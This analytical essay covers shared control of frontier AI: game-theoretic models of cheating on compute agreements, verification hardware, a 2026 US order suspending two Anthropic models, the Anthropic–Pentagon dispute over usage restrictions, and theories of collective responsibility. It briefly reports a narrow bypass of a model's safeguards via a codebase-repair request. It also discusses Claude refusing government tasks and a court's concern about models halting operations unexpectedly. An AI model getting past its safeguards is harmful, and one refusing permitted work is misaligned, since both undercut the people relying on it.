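Even a stable agreement can fail if one state suspects the other of cheating. Suppose W is 1.5, d is 10% and the first cheater has a 70% chance of winning. Cheating on an honest partner is worth 0.945, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement, so a state that trusts its rival keeps it. But if the rival cheats first, the honest state gets only 0.405, while two states that cheat at the same time get 0.675 each. A state therefore does better by cheating if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 17%. If quick detection reduces the first cheater's chance of winning to 60%, that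 threshold rises to 58%.

A state that is well ahead may not sign the agreement. With an 80% chance of winning, it would expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. It might sign if the other side offered better terms, or if both sides came to believe that the risk of catastrophe was above 17%, which would make the agreement worth more than racing.

### Why checking may be more stable than enforcing

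A flexHEG agreement can also work without a veto in the chips. The chips would report what they had done, and each government would decide how to respond to a violation. Aarne and Petrie conclude that this may well be more stable than having the chips enforce the rules.

Chips that enforce rules can make cheating more attractive than chips that only report violations, because they can slow the honest state's response. If the chips only report, the honest state can start racing as soon as it detects cheating, so the first cheater's chance of winning stays near 50% and cheating is worth about 0.68. If the chips enforce rules, the cheater has already found a way around them, while the honest state's chips are still restricted and it may need months to remove the restrictions. If this delay raises the cheater's chance of winning to 80%, cheating is worth 1.08.

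Enforced rules would be better than reporting if a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone had time to react. With near-immediate detection, it might have only hours, and in 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that a state could succeed that quickly. They also warn that an agreement based on reporting could collapse suddenly, because both states would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race. In the model, this danger makes cheating less attractive but worsens the outcome if someone cheats anyway.

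Either system requires chips that both sides trust. Each state might suspect the other of building in a secret weakness, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in every device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. Inspecting one in every thousand would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Sampling is useful against a state that needs many compromised devices to train a forbidden model, but much less useful against theft of the weights, which might take only one.

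### What exists in late 2026

Split keys need no new technology, but chips that several governments control jointly do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to control AI hardware as of April 2026 and put joint cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because no prototype existed. Built-in off-switches and flexHEGs were one category higher and still needed research. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, a meter built into the chip, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work on jointly controlled chips began now and took as long, they would be common some time between 2032 and the end of 2034.

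Some of the hardware needed to enforce a veto is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 chip contains keys added at manufacture, checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and can prove to an outsider what it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its chips. But these systems rely on the manufacturer's signature, and partners in a shared project would want to require several signatures, on hardware that could resist tampering by a government with physical access to it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes secure processing areas on chips as good enough to govern smaller models now, but not yet frontier models.

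American lawmakers are focusing on the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for the annual defence bill in November 2026, would require exporters to help verify that advanced chips had not reached forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between methods such as location signals and on-site audits.

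The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. He added that Nvidia had put nothing in writing, in an interview covered in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would not create a veto. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation.

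Partners might be able to check each other's data centres without waiting years for a new generation of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, using optical splitters and other equipment that is already available or easy to adapt. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The complete system is still only a concept, but it would provide the kind of checking that Aarne and Petrie favour.

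## Governments and AI firms blocking each other in 2026

A government whose law covers the developer can stop a frontier model without veto-enforcing chips, which may be years away. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026 by sending Anthropic a letter. At the time, Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the American military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

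### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the more capable model, while Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Three days later, the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic, this included foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

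The directive cited national security authorities and relied on export control law, which usually governs sales of goods and technology abroad. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes it as a licence requirement, meaning Anthropic needed the department's permission to give a foreigner access. The department can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did in August 2022 to restrict sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. American export law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so an export order can apply to a company's offices there.

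The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

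Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal bypass. The company argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release new models.

This is a good argument against the standard the government seemed to be applying, but it doesn't settle whether Fable 5 was safe. A bypass that exposes minor flaws in one test might expose serious ones in another, and Anthropic had seen only part of the evidence it was judging. The remedy was odd, though, because the directive did nothing about Americans, and a bypass works equally well for an American criminal.

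Anthropic wanted government officials to be able to veto unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the US directive. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

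An online service may have a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but these don't establish nationality, so it can't easily distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American one. A company that buys access for 5,000 employees would have to sort them by nationality, and the developer would have to trust the result. Anthropic would also have had to bar its own foreign employees from the models, possibly including people who kept the models running. The directive left no time to set any of this up.

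Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. These controls would let Americans keep working during the next order of this kind. They would also make such an order easier for the government to impose, because the order would no longer cut off American businesses and voters along with foreigners.

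### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards. This was probably because the department could approve a short list of organisations by name, but not Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), ending almost three weeks without public access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that the company had strengthened its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written in the letter of 26 June that Anthropic was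 committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

The outcome is consistent with both sides' accounts. Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding, which could plausibly be resolved in a few weeks. The government could say that it had found a weakness and that the company had dealt with it.

The letter changed the default in the negotiations. The models had been available unless the government acted, but after 12 June foreigners could not use them unless the government agreed, and Anthropic was losing business every day. Romer and Rosenthal's bargaining model predicts that a party facing a default this bad will accept more of what the other side proposes. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up, since it might have offered some of the same safeguards anyway.

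*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Although this was a request and not an order, it would have been hard to refuse after the same government had restricted Anthropic's models.

### Allies with access but no rights

As Anthropic described it, the directive covered any foreign national, with no general exception for allies. This was especially awkward for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. That work gave Britain no right to use the model and no say in whether to withdraw it.

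Anthropic could not fulfill its contracts with foreign customers without breaking American law. Talks between the company and the US government restored access. The table compares what an ally could have done the day after the order under different arrangements.

| What the ally holds | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| A customer contract | Moved to another supplier and perhaps claimed a refund |
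| Shares in the developer | Kept its share of any profits |
| Votes in a joint project under US law | Opposed the order, but not overturned it |
| A treaty promise of continued access | Accused the United States of a breach and retaliated |
| A copy of the weights and enough chips | Kept running the model |

Another American supplier would have been a weak fallback, given the request to OpenAI. An ally that wants protection from this kind of order needs a supplier under a different government, even if that supplier's models are worse.

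A treaty promise to consult before a suspension would probably have helped most, because the June dispute was partly about technical facts that British testers could have discussed. But the United States would have been very unlikely to promise never to act in an emergency.

Of the items in the table, only a copy of the weights lets an ally keep running the model without American consent. But the United States might claim that its export law covers the copy, as it does for Dutch chip-making machines. The ally would then have to choose between using the model and staying on good terms with Washington, and it would get no improved versions in the meantime.

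The suspension did limited harm to allies because Anthropic's other models stayed available and anyone could use Fable 5 again in July. The more lasting consequence is that foreign governments and companies now have to plan for another suspension, which might last longer or come after they have built the model into essential services.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in the autumn of 2025. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out its history in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

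The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company was also concerned that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

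The Pentagon argued that commanders should not need a company's approval for a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction.

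Anthropic's offer of exceptions made its restriction look more like a veto over operations, though the company presumably saw the offer as a concession. A commander can at least plan around a flat ban. When exceptions are available on request, the supplier makes a new decision each time, possibly in the middle of a battle.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

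On 24 February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March.

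### Contract terms and trained refusals

Anthropic's veto over military use was limited because, as Judge Lin found, the restrictions were purely contractual and not built into the model. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change a model it had delivered or switch it off. If the Pentagon had used Claude for surveillance in breach of the terms, the company might never have found out. Anthropic could have refused to supply the next model, but the military would have kept the old one.

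In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) stressed a different kind of restriction, observing that Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks. Claude had more than once failed to do what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

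Both descriptions can be true. Training can stop a model from answering even when nobody at the company objects to the request, which a contract term cannot do. A trained refusal is therefore a veto that the developer issues months in advance, without knowing the circumstances, and may be unable to withdraw quickly. This is a reliability problem for military users.

At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on this unpredictability, with Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other model of its kind. So unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and turned to its competitors, though it may be a reason to test every model carefully.

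### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
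| Required notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond, though urgency can delay this |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

The two courts disagreed partly because the laws they applied are worded differently. Congress passed the first law in 2010 to protect military systems, and the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Judge Lin held that an American company arguing openly about contract terms did not fit the definition. The second law, passed in 2018, does not require an adversary, so the D.C. Circuit could uphold the exclusion without deciding whether Anthropic was hostile.

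The courts also viewed the evidence differently. Judge Lin found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, and that the government had since abandoned its central claim that Anthropic had a back door into military systems. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the record did not describe any such measures that officials had considered.

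The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon had ample support for labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority found it enough that Claude had refused government tasks before and that a dispute over a current operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also worried about models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. The court left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance these risks, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

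The two courts reached different conclusions about free speech under the same First Amendment, so differences between the statutes can't explain that disagreement. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and the sanctions came a day after Amodei's statement. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Officials would be unlikely to negotiate a software contract with a company they suspected of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit's majority instead held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

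Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's reading because it tied the designation to the contract, not to Anthropic's publicity. The ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company supports Judge Lin's reading, because a dispute over one contract would not by itself require such a ban. The government may have had both motives. Judge Lin required it to show that it would have taken the same steps without Anthropic's public statements, and found that it had not shown this.

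The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Judge Lin thought the government should have heard Anthropic before imposing the sanctions, since nothing showed that the matter was urgent. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards as enough. A hearing after the sanctions is worth much less to a company whose customers start leaving within days.

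### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit majority upheld Anthropic's exclusion because it found that the company met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since the majority held that it did. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

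The dispute over the definition is about the phrase "otherwise manipulate". If it covers any change to how a product works, then a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks has manipulated it, even if it tells the customer. If the phrase takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", it covers only hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind.

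On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. On the majority's reading, almost any software supplier could be at risk, since most software restricts what its users can do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

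The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

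### Going elsewhere, punishing and compelling

The Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked, and neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed this. The government's other measures went further.

| Government action | What Anthropic would lose | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another supplier | The contract | Lawful |
| Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Military work, including as a subcontractor | Upheld under § 4713, struck down under § 3252 |
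| Order all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Government customers | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Forbid military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Many private customers | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Compel supply under the Defense Production Act | The right to refuse | Threatened in February |

A supplier can restrict the use of its own product, but the customer can go to another supplier. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed the deal's safety provisions as "safety theater" in a memo to employees, though the two companies' terms may have differed less than that suggests. Anthropic could stop the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons but could not stop it from building them with another company's model.

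Punishment makes refusal more expensive for a company. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, which is at least 20 times that amount. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Few companies would keep a restriction that cost them this much, and a smaller company might go out of business before it could win in court.

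The government's lawyers later described a much narrower policy than Hegseth had announced in his post. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Customers had to decide whether to keep using Claude before a court could settle what the post meant.

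Forcing Anthropic to comply would have removed its veto altogether. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It is less clear whether the Act lets the government rewrite a product's terms of use, or make a company retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks. Retraining would also depend on Anthropic's researchers, who could resign, so the government might gain formal authority over the model without much real authority.

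Judge Lin saw a contradiction in the government calling a company a security risk while threatening to use this law against it, since the law applies to suppliers the country needs. The two claims could both be true, because a military that depends on a supplier has reason to fear its refusal. But this kind of dependence calls for a second supplier or a firmer contract, and Hegseth's department already had other suppliers.

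### Why the host state's veto was stronger

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers, but the Pentagon had other suppliers, so the refusal did not stop the activities Anthropic objected to. To prevent them, the leading developers would all have had to keep the same restrictions, and an agreement to do so might break antitrust law.

In June, Anthropic could not move to another government's jurisdiction, at least not quickly. Its headquarters and much of its staff were in the United States, and moving its best models abroad could itself have required an export licence. A host state that can veto exports can therefore also stop a developer from relocating.

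The courts gave Anthropic some relief in the Pentagon dispute. On 26 March, 17 days after the company sued, Judge Lin issued an injunction that blocked the sanctions and stopped the wider boycott while the case continued. However, on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion under the other law. It considered the financial harm to one company less serious than the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

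A developer can expect even less help from the courts against an export order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for licence requirements, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but the June suspension lasted only 18 days, about as long as Judge Lin took to grant her first injunction. Anthropic complied with the order the same day and negotiated.

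The host state's veto can also harm the host state. The June order cut off American customers as well as foreign ones, and some government agencies were reportedly using an earlier Mythos model for cybersecurity. Officials who want a developer's next model have a reason to settle with that developer. In both disputes, Anthropic's usefulness may have protected it at least as much as its contracts did.

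These disputes suggest that a company's terms of use are a weak way for partners in a shared project to restrict the host state. Suppose Firm C's contract bans the use of the joint model for mass surveillance, and State A's security service wants the ban removed. A can take its business elsewhere, exclude C from public contracts or threaten to compel it to comply, and C must resist alone. If A had instead accepted the ban in a treaty with State B, it would have to break a promise to another government. B could then respond in ways that C cannot, such as withholding chip-making equipment. A future government of A might break the treaty anyway, but it would find it harder to present the ban as one company's attempt to dictate to the military.

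## Who is accountable when authority is shared

Unlike State B, people harmed by the joint model have no chip-making equipment to withhold, so they depend on someone being accountable for the decision.

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) calls that person or body a forum. It might be a court, a parliament or the project's other partners.

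A party has causal responsibility if it helped bring something about, and moral responsibility if it deserves praise or blame for it. The builders of A's data centres help cause everything the model does, but they are usually not to blame for it. Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* separates these two kinds and adds prospective responsibility, which concerns duties for the future. The party that is responsible in one of these senses is often not the one that is accountable. A minister may have to answer to parliament for an official's mistake, while a partner that secretly blocked a useful model may deserve blame but never have to explain itself.

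### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Thompson argued that because so many officials contribute to government decisions, "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible". Philip Pettit (2007) went further and described a problem of "no hands", in which a group is to blame for something although none of its members is.

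Suppose the three partners vote separately on whether a model passes each of three tests, and release it if it passes all of them.

| | Biological weapons | Hacking | Deception | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| State B | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Firm C | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |

If a shared project releases a model that every partner considers unsafe, Pettit's argument implies that none of the partners is responsible, because they all opposed the result.

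Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions too quick. Their formal theory, which they develop further in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), makes a person responsible for a feature of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
2. The person's action was a necessary part of some set of actual actions that was enough to produce that feature.
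3. The person had a reasonable alternative with a better chance of not contributing, given what they expected the others to do.

Under the second condition, a vote can be a cause even when it didn't change the outcome. Suppose all three partners approve a model under a 2-of-3 rule. A's and B's votes would have been enough together, but neither would have been enough alone. B therefore can't excuse itself by pointing out that A and C would have released the model anyway.

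A responsibility void is an outcome, or a feature of one, for which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. On this account, the three-test vote need not create a void, because any partner could have prevented the release by voting that the model failed a test the partner thought it had passed. A void arises only if the partners had a moral duty to vote honestly on each test. A project would normally want its safety experts to vote honestly, so it should also hold a final vote on the release.

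### Is State B responsible?

Braham and van Hees write about individual people, so applying their conditions here means treating each government or firm as one agent. Suppose release needs the consent of all three partners.

| What happens | Responsible for the result |
|---|---|
| All three approve a model, each thinking the others might too | All three |
| B refuses, A and C approve | B |
| A and B refuse, C approves | A and B |
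| All three approve, each justifiably certain that another will refuse | Nobody |

In the first case, B contributed to the release and could have avoided this by refusing. If the model causes harm, B's responsibility also depends on what it could have known. All three partners might have relied on a false safety report that they had no reason to doubt. Braham and van Hees call this kind of gap in responsibility an epistemic void and think it unlikely in committees. It seems more likely in a project whose partners all depend on one laboratory. But if B knew that the laboratory was sometimes wrong, refusing would have been more likely to avoid the harm, and B would have to argue that refusing was unreasonable.

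B could also plead duress. A bank teller who could stop a robbery only by risking death isn't responsible for the robbery, and a government that approved a model under a serious threat from the host state might have a similar defence. Or B could plead ignorance of how other partners use the model. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

If B blocks a useful model, B alone is responsible for the model's absence, but it will probably face less pressure to explain its decision than if it had approved a harmful model. Someone who loses money because of a model's mistake can complain, but a patient whom an unreleased model would have helped may never find out. A veto holder that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse too often.

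The last row of the table shows a danger that arises only when more than one partner has a veto. A might approve a model to please C, certain that B will block it, while B approves it to please C, certain that A will block it. This gap in responsibility exists only if every partner is certain that another will block the model, and such certainty is rare. A partner that merely expects someone else to refuse still bears responsibility, but it may check the model less carefully.

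### Voids or fragmentation

Responsibility is fragmented when different parties are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees prove that, with at least three possible outcomes, only a dictatorial decision rule can prevent both voids and fragmentation. Under such a rule, a single party can force any outcome it likes.

The proof starts with the whole group, which can force any outcome if its members act together. It then shows that, without voids or fragmentation, the smallest group able to force a given outcome must have just one member, who must be the same for every outcome.

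The theorem means that a shared project with three or more options will have some combination of choices that leads to a void or to fragmentation. It doesn't show how often this will happen. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no votes, and unanimity can avoid both problems when each partner thinks the others might approve.

Fragmentation is easy to produce when the partners have more options. Suppose any of three partners, A, B and C, can stop a release. If none does, any of them can insist on offering the model only as a service, and the project publishes the weights only if all three choose publication. Each partner expects the other two to choose publication. A and C do, but B insists on a service, so the project offers the model only as a service.

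B is then responsible for every feature of this outcome. A and C are responsible only for the model becoming available in some form, which either of them could have prevented. If the service harms someone, A and C can argue that they chose neither the service nor its terms, although they also wanted the riskier option.

Braham and van Hees use the same rules to illustrate fragmentation, but in their example one player stops everything. By their own definition, that player alone is responsible, because the others' choices no longer contribute to the result. This slip in the example doesn't affect the theorem.

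Voids can also come from poor coordination. Suppose A and B each have time to run one test, on hacking or biological weapons, and cannot find out which the other will choose. Both test for hacking, so nobody tests for biological weapons. Neither could have made a choice more likely to avoid the gap. The project could have prevented this void by assigning the tests in advance.

Braham and van Hees choose fragmentation over a void, because a void lets everyone escape responsibility for a serious harm. Under fragmentation, though, partners can dispute which features matter most and how much each should pay.

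### Whom people actually blame

In experiments, people often blame whoever acted last or most visibly. In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) put participants in groups of four. The first person could give everyone five points, or give nine each to themselves and a second person and one each to the other two. The first person could also leave this choice to the second, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two could then give up a point to reduce the others' earnings.

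When a first mover delegated the choice and the second person chose the unfair split, recipients directed most of their punishment at the second person and largely spared the first. More than half of first movers delegated when recipients could punish them, compared with fewer than a fifth when recipients could not. Partners in an AI project might likewise hand an unpopular decision to Firm C or an expert panel, even if they know what it will decide.

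In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (2015), Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy had groups of three vote one after another, by majority, on whether to share money fairly with recipients who had no vote. Recipients punished the voter whose vote decided an unfair result significantly more than others who had voted for it. Some voters also seemed to vote strategically so that a later voter would have to decide. If partners in shared AI development approve a release in turn, the last to sign may take most of the blame, even though a unanimity rule makes every signature equally necessary. Voting simultaneously would prevent partners from leaving the decision to a later voter.

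In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (2015), Raymond Duch, Wojtek Przepiorka and Randolph Stevenson gave members of a group different numbers of votes and let recipients punish them individually for unfair decisions. Recipients mainly targeted the member who made the proposal and the member with the most votes. There was only weak evidence that they targeted members with a veto.

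If the public reacts as the participants did, people will blame C for proposing a harmful release and largely overlook B, which could have stopped it. Under Forethought's plan, they would probably blame the United States, because it would have the largest share of the vote. But these experiments involved small sums and simple choices. After a disaster, journalists and courts would have more time to find out who could have prevented it.

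In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993), G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared elections in 19 industrial democracies between 1969 and 1988. They rated how clear it was who was responsible for policy. This is harder to tell when, for example, several parties govern together or the opposition controls a second chamber. Governments lost votes over a poor economy where responsibility was clear, but the economy made much less difference where responsibility was unclear.

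Researchers have since disagreed about why the effect occurs, and even about whether it exists. Terry Royed, Kevin Leyden and Stephen Borrelli (2000) found little support for the hypothesis. Sara Hobolt, James Tilley and Susan Banducci (2013) found that a government's cohesion mattered more than the formal division of power. If the same holds for an AI project, a public quarrel over who approved a model would hinder accountability more than the number of vetoes in the treaty would.

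### How international law divides responsibility

The UN's International Law Commission adopted its *Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* in 2011. They are not a treaty, though courts sometimes use them. They apply only when someone has broken an international obligation, and a harmful release of an AI model may not break one, since few international rules deal specifically with such releases.

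Suppose A and B create an organisation with its own legal personality, and it releases a model in breach of such an obligation. Under the Articles, the organisation is responsible for what its organs and agents do. A member state isn't responsible merely for taking part in the decision under the organisation's rules, so B's failure to use its veto would rarely be enough to make B responsible. B could become responsible if it knowingly assisted the wrongful act, directed or coerced the organisation, or used the organisation to evade one of B's own obligations.

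*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper et al., 2020) is a non-binding set of principles written by scholars. The principles apply when several states or organisations commit wrongful acts that contribute to a single, indivisible injury. They focus especially on joint and several responsibility, under which a victim can claim the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. That wrongdoer must then recover the others' shares from them.

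Dutch courts have treated the power to prevent an act as relevant to responsibility for it. In July 1995, Dutch soldiers serving as UN peacekeepers at Srebrenica made Bosnian Muslim men leave their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed the men. In a 2011 case about three of them, an appeal court in The Hague considered whether the Netherlands had the power to prevent the Dutch soldiers' conduct, and held the country responsible. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in 2013.

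In a separate case about roughly 350 other men, the Supreme Court held in 2019 that the Netherlands was liable for 10% of the relatives' losses, because the men would have had an estimated 10% chance of survival if the soldiers had let them stay. A court applying this approach to an AI project might ask how likely it is that B's refusal would have prevented the harm. If A and C could have released the model without B, that likelihood might be close to zero.

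The relatives could sue the Netherlands but not the United Nations, which has immunity in national courts. Haitians met the same obstacle after UN peacekeepers brought cholera to their country in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused their compensation claims in 2013, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that some international organisations can face lawsuits over their commercial activities, which might include selling access to a model. The partners in a shared AI project could still write wider immunity into its founding treaty.

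The International Court of Justice is no substitute, because only states can bring cases there, and only against states that accept its jurisdiction. It also declines to decide a case that would require a ruling on the conduct of an absent state. In 1995 it dismissed Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor on that ground, because Indonesia had not consented to take part. One partner in an AI project could therefore protect another by staying out of court.

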